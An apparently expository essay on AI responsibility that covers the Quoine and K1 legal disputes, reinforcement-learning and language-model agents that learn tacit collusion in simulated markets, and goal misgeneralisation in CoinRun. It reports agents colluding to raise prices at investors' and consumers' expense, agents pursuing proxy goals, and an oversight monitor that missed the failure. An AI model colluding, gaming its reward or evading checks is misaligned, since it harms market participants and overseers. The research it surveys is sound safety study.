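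The trial judge, whom the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Simmons & Simmons, writing after the trial but before the appeal, thought the outcome might differ for a non-deterministic system. Whether a programmer decided the system's output is a better dividing line than whether the system is deterministic. A network whose parameters are fixed after training can give the same output every time for the same input, even though no programmer decided what that output should be. In hand-written code the two properties go together, so the court did not need to separate them.

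Parts of the judgment would still work for a learned system. The majority also took into account what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. That would cover an operator who notices that a network is profiting from errors and leaves it running for that reason. Mance's test would apply to a network unchanged, because it depends only on how the trade looks to a reasonable trader. The test makes trades less certain, since a court may undo one that seemed final. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already generated sales on nine other exchanges of almost a third of the bitcoins it had gained.

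### The responsibility gap

Years before either dispute, Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms done by learning machines. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do. The operator is therefore responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

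A machine that keeps learning while it works disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed. No one could have found the fault by inspecting the network beforehand, because people can only infer what a network has learned by testing it. In his view, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help either, because it does not rule out the one failure that did the harm. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for something they could not control, but he also thinks society cannot do without such machines.

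The usual reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable system know they cannot predict it. They can decline to use it, try it on a small scale or limit the damage it can do, and they can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, partly because there may be no safer system to choose.

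The reply is less convincing when deploying the system was reasonable. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist and sometimes raises a false alarm. A clinic that tested the program carefully and told patients its limits may have been right to use it, even if one patient then suffers months of needless fear. Blaming the clinic for that patient's diagnosis would be odd, but making the clinic or its insurer pay could still be fair. The reply therefore shows who should compensate the victim more clearly than who is to blame, and Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together.

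Even people who are answerable in principle may not be held responsible in practice. In *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (The Irish Times, 2023), Matthias argues that closing this responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### The gap and the two disputes

The K1 dispute does not fit Matthias's argument well. He says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack. K1 may have processed far more news than any trader could read, but it placed no more than one trade a day, so someone at Tyndaris could have reviewed each order. The US government announces the dates of its inflation figures in advance, so the reviewer could have asked, for instance, whether to hold $1.5 billion of futures on one of those days. VWM wanted people kept out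 of the trading, and Tyndaris agreed to this. Li also did not need K1 and could have hired a human manager instead.

The reply is stronger, but it could apply to several parties. In the NZ Herald, the lawyers Liz Blythe and Zoe Sims list Tyndaris, Costa, the staff who ran K1 from day to day, 42.cx and Li himself as possibly responsible. A rule that whoever deploys a system must answer for it does not determine how to divide the loss between a manager who ran K1 and an investor who had asked for a fund without human intervention. That division depends on the contract and on what Costa told Li. A judge could have settled much of this from e-mails, witnesses and K1's specification, without knowing why K1 predicted a rise on 14 February.

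Simmons & Simmons found another issue in the parties' arguments, which was whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager in using K1. K1's internals would have mattered more to this issue. If nobody could explain the signals, Tyndaris would have had to defend its trust in them with test results alone. Simmons & Simmons doubted that a court would soon accept the excuse that the computer did it.

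The Quoine case involved no machine learning, yet nobody foresaw the trades. Boonen had made no error, because his software did what he had designed it to do. The case therefore falls outside Matthias's claim that errors in conventional software are always the programmer's, and that the programmer can rightly answer for them. As in the flash crash, the result depended on things outside the program, in this case Quoine's passwords and its customers' loans.

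The Singapore Court of Appeal decided the case without finding that anyone had foreseen the trades. The majority reasoned that both sides had chosen to trade through programs, without bargaining for a right to review the results, and had to accept what the programs did within their settings. This reasoning is close to the reply to Matthias. Mance thought the majority read too much into that choice. In his view, people who let a computer trade for them accept some risk, but not the risk of being bound by the results of an obvious breakdown.

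## Trading programs that learned not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied trading programs that worked out their own rules by reinforcement learning, unlike the fallback price in the Quoine case, which a programmer had typed in. The programs traded in a simulated market. Each one's only objective was its own profit, and they had no way to exchange messages. They learned to trade less aggressively, and each earned more than it would have by competing. They did this for one of two unrelated reasons, depending on the market, and you can't tell which from their profits alone.

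### Learning a table of values

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total profit that will follow if the program takes that action in that state and chooses the best actions afterward. Later profit counts for less because each step into the future multiplies it by a discount factor ρ, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.

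After each trade, the program updates a single cell:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the state, x is the action, π is the profit the trade just made, and s′ is the next state. The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for s′. The learning rate α, which was 0.01, sets how much weight the new experience gets.

Suppose a cell contains 100, the trade makes a profit of 6, and the highest value in the next row is 110. The new experience is worth 6 + 0.95 × 110 = 110.5, so the updated cell contains 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 110.5 = 100.105. The trade went better than the old estimate, so the estimate rises by a hundredth of the difference.

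Most of the time, the program picks the action with the highest Q-value in the current row, which researchers call exploitation. It sometimes picks an action at random instead, which they call exploration, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. Nearly all trades are random at first, and the share of random trades then shrinks towards zero.

Each program in these experiments can be inspected in full. It is a table of 46,500 numbers, one for each combination of the last price (31 levels), the value of the last asset (10 levels), the value of the current one (10 levels) and the order size the program can choose (15 options). Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is so transparent. But when several programs learn at once, each one changes the profits from which the others learn. The researchers consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to prove general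 results about where such a system ends up, so they ran it to find out.

### A market where holding back pays

The simulated market extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset whose true value becomes known at the end of the period. Two Q-learning programs know the value in advance. A noise trader places random orders, like people who sell because they need cash. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more the further the price falls below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' and the noise trader's orders, but not who placed them.

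If the asset is worth more than average, both programs gain by buying, but every order pushes up the price they both pay. Suppose an order of one unit would move the price from its average to the asset's true value. Two competing programs would buy 1/3 of a unit each, which moves the price two thirds of the way and leaves each a profit of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If they acted as a cartel, they would buy only 1/4 each, the price would move halfway, and each would earn 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5% more. Either could then earn still more for one period by buying extra at the other's expense, which is why cartels tend to break down.

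Dou and colleagues measure where the programs end up between these two outcomes:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In this formula, π is the programs' average profit, π_N is the competitive profit, and π_M is the cartel profit. A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped only when no program in any session had changed its strategy for a million periods. In a quiet market, with almost no random trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, which put profits about 10% above the competitive level. Each program earned about 54 per period, compared with the roughly 49 under competition and 55 in a cartel that the model's formulas imply. In a noisy market, where the random orders were about as large as each program's own, each program again earned about 54.

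Other traders lost money as a result. In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news lost about 108 per period between them. In the noisy one, they lost 88 and the noise trader lost 20. Prices were also less informative about what the assets were worth, because the programs with that information traded less on it.

### Restraint backed by a threat

In the quiet market, the programs had learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back as long as prices move moderately. A large price move suggests that one of them has bought too much, and the others respond by trading aggressively for a while. This lowers everyone's profit, so a trader that cheats loses more than it gains.

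The programs learned this behaviour without reasoning about threats. At first both traded at random, and large orders did well against a random rival, so large orders came to have the highest Q-values. As random trading declined, both programs placed large orders at the same time, which moved prices strongly and reduced profits, so the Q-values of large orders slowly fell. In states where the last price move had been moderate, they eventually fell below the Q-values of small orders. Small orders cause moderate price moves, which lead back to the same states, so the programs kept placing small orders and profiting from them. After a large price move, however, large orders still had the highest Q-value, so both programs traded aggressively. This worked as a punishment even though neither program had any information about who else was in the market.

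To check this account, the researchers disturbed pairs of programs that had finished learning, first by adding an unexpected order that pushed the price against them. When this order was 0.25% the size of a program's usual order, the programs traded as before. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next period, and by a similar amount each time. A gradual reaction would have grown with the disturbance, so this pattern suggests a trigger.

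The researchers then forced one program to trade more than it had learned to for one period. That program earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, the researchers removed the last price from the state, so the programs could no longer react to it. Programs that learned under this restriction made no excess profit.

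### Good trades dropped after bad luck

The programs can detect cheating from the price only if the price mostly reflects their own trades. In the noisy market, random orders hid the effect of those trades, and the programs learned no trigger strategy. They avoided competing because of a flaw in how they learned.

The program corrects overestimates caused by good luck, but underestimates caused by bad luck tend to last. Suppose a large order earns 12 on average and a small one earns 10, ignoring future profits. If a run of good luck raises the estimate for the large order to 16, the program keeps placing large orders, and their ordinary results bring the estimate back to 12. If a run of bad luck lowers the estimate to 8, the program switches to small orders and hardly ever places a large one again, so the estimate stays at 8.

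This affects large orders most, because a random price move changes the profit on every unit the program buys. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning, because the program stops making aggressive trades that would have been profitable. A program that makes this mistake alone earns less, but when both programs make it, prices move less and both earn more. The researchers call this route "artificial stupidity" and the trigger strategy "artificial intelligence".

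The forced trade had a different effect here. The program forced to trade more still earned extra profit at the other's expense, but it went back to its usual order in the next period because, with α at 0.01, a single good result barely changes the table. The other program didn't react at all, so there was no threat to deter the first from trading more.

Which of the two mechanisms appears also depends on how many investors ignore news. When few do, the market maker sets prices mainly by what the orders reveal about the asset, and the programs have to trade cautiously to keep their advantage. Noise then dominates the price even if there is little random trading, and only over-pruning appears.

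### The same profit under changed conditions

An observer who knew only that each program earned 54 could not predict what would happen if the market changed, because the two mechanisms respond differently to most of the changes that Dou and colleagues tested or discussed.

| Change | Trigger strategy | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Excess profit falls | Excess profit rises |
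| Programs give more weight to future profit | Excess profit rises | Hardly any effect |
| More programs in the market | Excess profit falls once there are four or more | Excess profit falls |
| One program trades too much once | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other program does not react |
| A rule limits the programs' memory or complexity | May remove the threat | May make the bias worse |

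Excess profit therefore follows a U shape as random trading increases. It falls at first because noise weakens the threat, then rises as over-pruning becomes the stronger effect. Someone who had studied only the quiet market would expect more noise to bring more competition, but that is wrong for a very noisy market.

The last row of the table matters most to a regulator. If the programs hold back because each reacts to the last price, a rule that stops them from using past prices might restore competition. If over-pruning is the cause, the programs make little use of the last price anyway, and Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs could drop even more of the trades that keep prices accurate. They did not test any particular regulation.

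The forced trade and the trained table can each help distinguish the mechanisms. The forced trade requires no knowledge of the internals, but someone has to think of the test and be able to stop and restart the market. From the table, a reader could tell whether a program is set to retaliate, because the order size with the highest Q-value depends on the last price in the quiet market and hardly does in the noisy one. But the table doesn't show whether a low Q-value for large orders is correct. The value could be low because large orders earn little or because the program was unlucky with them early on. Finding out which takes more trades, because the answer depends on the market.

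### A dispute that began with shop prices

This research builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. They simulated two firms that sold similar products and used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one program was forced to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, which the researchers interpreted as punishment.

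Other economists doubted that interpretation and traced the high prices to the way the programs learn. Some showed that high prices can arise among programs that make no threats. If the critics are right, the prices are more like an error than a strategy, and better learning should remove them. Dou and colleagues answer that both explanations can be true, in different markets. They acknowledge that their over-pruning result may not count as collusion under the 2020 paper's terminology.

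Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested both settings by copying a running market, forcing one program in the copy to deviate, and comparing the copy with the original. In the pricing game, the rival responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that made the first cut lost money. A firm maximizing only its current profit would have cut its price by just 0.29 to 0.44 times the initial cut. The Q-learning programs' much larger response supports the original claim of punishment.

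Tran and Yu found over-pruning in the trading game. The programs had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, yet the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Programs designed to maximize only current profit held back even more, although the threat of future retaliation could not influence them. The effect disappeared when Tran and Yu changed the learning rule so that a program also updated its estimates for actions it had not taken. With less noise, the rival did react to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. This does not contradict Dou and colleagues, because Tran and Yu's market has no investors who ignore news, and in theory trigger strategies cannot last without such investors.

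A deviation test can also count ordinary profit-maximising behaviour as punishment. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, looked at what an ordinary profit-maximising firm would have done after each forced price cut. When the rival could see the cut, this response accounted for a third to a half of what the test would otherwise have counted as punishment. After they removed that part, their planned test for learned punishment was inconclusive. They had expected it to have only about an even chance of detecting an effect, so the result is weak evidence either way.

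In the main experiment, some Q-learning programs always faced the same competitor, while others changed partners at random. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly levels, and profits were higher in all twenty pairs of runs. Prices rose just as much when the programs couldn't see their rivals' prices. A program can't punish a price cut it can't see, so something else must have raised prices in those runs. One possible explanation is that when one program tries a high price, its rival also earns more, whatever the rival is charging. Two programs that keep meeting would then learn from the same good results, and their profit estimates would rise together. The researchers preregistered the comparison between fixed and changing partners, but not the one between visible and hidden prices, so the second finding needs to be replicated.

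### Language models that set prices

Firms have begun to use language models to set prices, and these models can't be printed as a table of 46,500 numbers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model, set prices against each other in a simulated market. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but were not told how demand worked. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit settled about 22% above the competitive price, while two whose objective covered only the current period charged roughly the competitive price.

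Some, but not all, differences between the agents shrank the effect. Prices ended up 10% above the competitive level when one agent was patient and the other was not, and 7% above when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices ended up between 2% and 8% above the competitive level. But pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one left prices 21% above that level, as the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

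Adding competitors also lowered prices, but gradually. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. These results make it doubtful that findings about two identical agents apply to markets of dissimilar ones. The figures come from DeepSeek-R1 agents in one simulated market, but the researchers report that their main findings also held for a second model, GPT-5-mini.

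Keppo and colleagues do not try to establish why the agents keep prices high. They argue that language models are black boxes even to the firms that use them, and that consumers pay the same high price whatever the cause. In their view, measuring prices is the only feasible way to diagnose the problem for now. The harm to consumers is indeed the same, but a remedy depends on the cause, and Tran and Yu's copied markets show that researchers can learn something about the cause without examining the model's internals.

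Tran and Yu trained a small language model by reinforcement learning against each of two opponents. One copied the model's last price, so undercutting it was profitable only briefly. The other repeatedly undercut the monopoly price. The researchers then let each trained model play against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but they responded differently to a 10% price cut. Models trained against the copying opponent ignored the cut, which made it profitable, while models trained against the undercutting opponent matched it in full, so the seller that cut its price lost money.

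Even the second result was fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable, and in two of those the margin was narrow. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The language models hardly ever tried the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting opponent, so none discovered it on its own.

### What the agents write about price wars

A language model can write out its reasoning, which a Q-learning program can't, and that text might reveal a threat. Keppo and colleagues found that the patient agents wrote about avoiding destructive price wars, but treat these passages as suggestive rather than as an explanation of the mechanism.

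Tran and Yu compared such text with what the models did. Several freely available models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts, though only two of its eight sessions reached prices like a cartel's. In a trading market where agents could send one message per period, agents based on another model mostly proposed acting together. None made threats, and none responded when another agent stopped acting with the others.

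An investigator who relied on the text would therefore have accused several agents of threats they never carried out. Investigators can still use the text to decide what to test. If an agent writes that it will respond to any price cut, the obvious next experiment is to force one.

### From a simulated market to a real one

In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Dou and colleagues call their experiments a qualitative proof of concept. The simulations show that programs can reach these outcomes without being told to cooperate, but not how often this happens on real exchanges or how much it costs investors there.

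The programs learned too slowly for any firm to let them experiment with its money, but that does not rule out the problem because, as Dou and colleagues point out, hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Sessions lasted between roughly 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, 20 million periods would fill more than three years of ordinary US trading days, and 50 billion would fill more than 8,000 years.

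In the experiments, the two programs learned against each other, but two real firms would more likely train their programs separately, against whatever rivals their own simulators contain. Arslan and colleagues' results suggest that meeting the same partner throughout learning matters, and those of Keppo and colleagues suggest that dissimilar agents coordinate less well. Neither study examined separately trained trading programs that meet for the first time on an exchange.

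In the simulations, all the programs also used the same algorithm with the same settings. According to the March 2025 version, this helps but is not necessary for either mechanism, and real firms may end up with similar programs because they build on the same underlying models. Competition often failed to remove over-pruning. When the researchers let the programs adjust how accurately they learned, the programs often settled on less accurate learning, although any one of them could have gained by improving alone.

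There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and co-authors, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them. That fits the simulations, but it concerns the prices of goods. For securities, Goldstein notes in his 2026 slides for the European Central Bank that data limitations make empirical work difficult. He argues that experiments on programs raise fewer doubts about realism than experiments on human volunteers. That is fair to the extent that the program in the experiment resembles the one a firm would use, though the experiment still simplifies the surrounding market.

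The slides also report a newer simulation in which programs plan over several periods. These programs learned to buy aggressively at the same time, creating a price bubble, and then to sell together, causing a sudden fall. In the flash crash of 2010, programs that nobody had designed to work together also amplified a fall. Unlike those programs, the simulated ones profited from the pattern and learned to repeat it. The slides give no estimate of how likely this is in a real market, and they note that human traders may still have an advantage over such programs in many cases.

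### Competition law and the missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, also covers collusion in financial markets. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcement concentrates on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. This makes sense for human cartels, since experiments and past cases suggest that people usually need to talk to sustain a cartel. Investigators can look for the e-mails and meetings in which competitors settled on a price.

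The simulated programs left no such evidence. They sent no messages, and their operators told them only to make a profit, as any competing firm would. An investigator who seized every document would find that two firms had separately and lawfully decided to use learning programs. Fully understanding why the programs held back would not solve the legal problem, because there would still be no agreement between the firms.

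Some critics think "collusion" is the wrong word. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the 44 pages of Dou and colleagues' paper, although that paper's abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He argues that collusion means secret agreement, so the word doesn't apply where there was no agreement.

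Brown has a point if "collusion" is used in its everyday and legal sense. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain for a while by deviating at the others' expense. Tran and Yu also require that the others respond in a way that makes deviating unprofitable. The trigger strategy meets both definitions. Over-pruning meets only the first, and calling it collusion suggests that the programs discipline one another, which they do not.

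The definition of collusion would determine what conduct the law could cover. The March 2025 version mentions a proposal, which the economist Joseph Harrington discussed in 2018, to define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. An authority could then test for punishment as researchers do, by forcing one program to deviate and checking how the others respond. It would need a copy of each program and a realistic copy of the market, and a program that kept learning after it was copied might behave differently by the time of the trial.

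Such a law would catch the programs in the quiet market but miss those in the noisy one, where other investors lose just as much. Banning excess profit would cover both, but a court would then have to work out what competitive profit would have been. A formula gives that figure in the simulation, but nobody knows it in a real market, and a firm that traded cautiously for good reasons could look guilty.

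Authorities can also regulate what firms do before their programs start trading. Keppo and colleagues link their result on unequal access to data to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage. The department accused the company, which sells rent-setting software, of helping competitors coordinate by sharing information. A supplier that sells the same program to competitors may connect them even if they never speak to each other, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Platforms that match buyers and sellers could change how often the same programs meet. These measures all target contact or similarity between firms, so they would do less about over-pruning, a bias each program can acquire on its own.

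## CoinRun: an agent trained to fetch a coin that learned to run to the right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and pits, and picks up a coin. Researchers trained neural networks to play it, rewarding them only for picking up the coin, and the networks played well. When the researchers moved the coin, the figure ran past it to the right-hand end of the level. The high score had been consistent with two goals, getting the coin and running to the right, just as equal profits in the simulated markets could come from two mechanisms. CoinRun is also a rare case in which people had looked inside such a network before anyone knew that it would fail.

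### A correct reward and a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if, after its environment changes, the agent still acts capably but earns little of the reward R that people trained it to maximise, because it behaves as though it were maximising a different reward R′. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has failed in a more ordinary way, because its skills have not carried over to the new environment.

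A badly chosen reward causes a different failure from the one in CoinRun. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. Those systems did well on the measure people had given them. An agent with a misgeneralised goal does badly on its own training reward, so correcting the reward would not help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes CoinRun's goal as correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The paper notes that a system can have both faults at once.

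Here, "goal" describes behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a network if it performs some task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally or wants to reach it.

### Moving the coin

In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Training ran for 200 million steps. The agent's network takes in the screen as pixels. Its actor output gives a probability for each possible move, and its critic output estimates the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but only the actor determines the moves during play.

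The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

This would have been hard to spot from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. But a program that picked at random among moves to the right collected it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it. The trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and pits. An operator who saw only the 59% might wrongly conclude that the agent had partly understood its task. Watching it play would correct that impression, since in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

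When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after moved coins far more often. An agent needed more varied training in a similar game, where it had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers retrained it with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

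### Why the training score could not separate the goals

Let τ be one complete attempt at a level, R(τ) the reward the agent earned for the coin, and R′(τ) what it would have earned if the designers had rewarded reaching the end instead. In every training level the coin is at the end, so

R(τ) = R′(τ)

for every attempt. The training algorithm adjusts the network using only the screens, the moves and the rewards. If the designers had rewarded reaching the end, all of these would have been the same. Given the same starting values and the same random choices, training would have produced the same network, down to the last parameter. More training on these levels could not have favoured the coin over the end, and neither could any number of tests on new levels from the same generator.

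When several policies fit the training data equally well, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the network and the training algorithm to settle on some policies rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. Moving right appears to have been easier to learn than moving to the coin.

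Shah and colleagues treat this as a case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, but one where the network remains competent at whatever it does. Even if the reward perfectly captures what people want, it may not determine which goal the network learns.

That competence can make matters worse. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting. The researchers deliberately built most of their examples, but they found this one in an existing system.

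Researchers also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. The agent again ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same average reward as before, so it had been collecting coins only by accident. When they trained it with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, it learned to collect coins anywhere.

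An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data partly distinguish it from the right one. Another of the researchers' agents earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields for protection, but these earned no points. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps without changing anything else. Once its shields had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had collected apples in training, and only apples had earned it points, but the short episodes had given it little practice without monsters.

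Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples built to show the failure provide little evidence of how common it is. They also acknowledge that their account shows an agent may learn either goal but doesn't predict which.

### The coin on the attribution map

Two years before these papers, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun network in detail in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it for about 2 billion steps on ordinary levels, with the coin always at the end, and it failed only about 1 level in 200.

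Their main tool was attribution, which divides an output among the things that contributed to it. They set all the signals in one middle layer to zero, raised them to their actual values in ten steps, and measured at each step how strongly the critic's estimate responded. Adding up the responses gives each part of the layer a share of the difference between the critic's actual estimate and its estimate with the layer at zero. They then coloured the screen to show which objects the shares belonged to.

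The coin usually raised the network's estimated chance of success, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

The researchers also tested their interpretation of the network by editing its parameters to remove the signal they had linked to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, since making them invisible raised the share to 32.20%. But the edit showed that the signal influenced what the agent did, which a plausible picture alone would not establish.

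Some of the researchers who moved the coin later ran this same network on their altered levels, in a slightly different version of the game. It ignored the coin too, although someone who saw these maps would expect the agent to go after the coin wherever it was.

Hilton and colleagues came close to finding the problem. They noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with similar results. They offered this as a possible reason why some objects had the wrong sign on their maps, but they did not ask what the agent would do if the coin and the wall were in different places. Both of their edits blinded the network to hazards. If they had blinded it to the coin and it had still finished its levels, they would have had a strong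 hint that it was not relying on the coin.

They were not looking for a wrong goal, so their study is not a fair test of whether someone looking for one could have found it. But it does show that careful and partly verified work on a network's internals can leave the most important fact about its behaviour undiscovered. Other people had proposed tests for this kind of failure without examining a trained network. Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for the cheese maze to a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, and the idea for another game, in which an agent trained to open chests hoards useless keys, to a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett. Anyone who reads CoinRun's level generator can see that the coin is always on the right, and can then ask whether the agent has learned to go to the coin or just to go right.

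### A critic and an actor with different goals

Once they knew about the failure, Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates of the network's critic for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Their own attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin had some effect.

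The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. The actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned the intended goal.

An engineer who tried to predict the agent's behaviour from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong even after reading the critic correctly. The maps that Hilton and colleagues used to show the coin as a positive sign likewise explained the critic's estimate rather than the actor's choice of move.

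### An agent that asked for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to catch the failure while it was happening. Whenever a CoinRun agent was uncertain about its next move, it could hand control to a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. Asking for help improved the results, but the first agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, which it had never seen in training. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when uncertain.

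To find out why, the researchers trained two helper programs on the altered levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the supervisor should move. The helper that received the screen image chose the supervisor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal state, taken from the next-to-last layer of its network. It chose the supervisor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

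The evidence points that way but is indirect. A helper may fail to use information that is there, and the coin may register in earlier layers and drop out later. Hilton and colleagues found their coin signal in a middle layer of a different CoinRun network. A more direct check is a linear probe, which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a score for each possible answer k,

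l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of the network's internal signals and w_k is a list of weights that researchers fit to examples. If no weights could separate screens with a coin from screens without one, the case would be much stronger.

But a probe fitted to ordinary CoinRun levels could mislead. In those levels, the coin comes into view only when the end wall does, so a probe that detects the wall could appear to detect the coin. Researchers would have to move the coin to tell which one the probe detects, and they would then no longer need the probe to discover the failure, because they could watch the agent run past the coin.

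The study by Trinh and colleagues came after the failure was known, and it is useful in practice because it explains why one safeguard didn't work. A monitor that reads only a network's internal state cannot detect something the network has discarded.

### Colour, shape and a thousand agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent appeared to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

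*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) checked that description by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze, where a training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, again chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

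A computer stores an image as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, called channels. Yellow is high in red and green and low in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. The choice makes no difference in training, but an agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a pure green line against a black background, though it can see a yellow gem. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many showed no strong preference.

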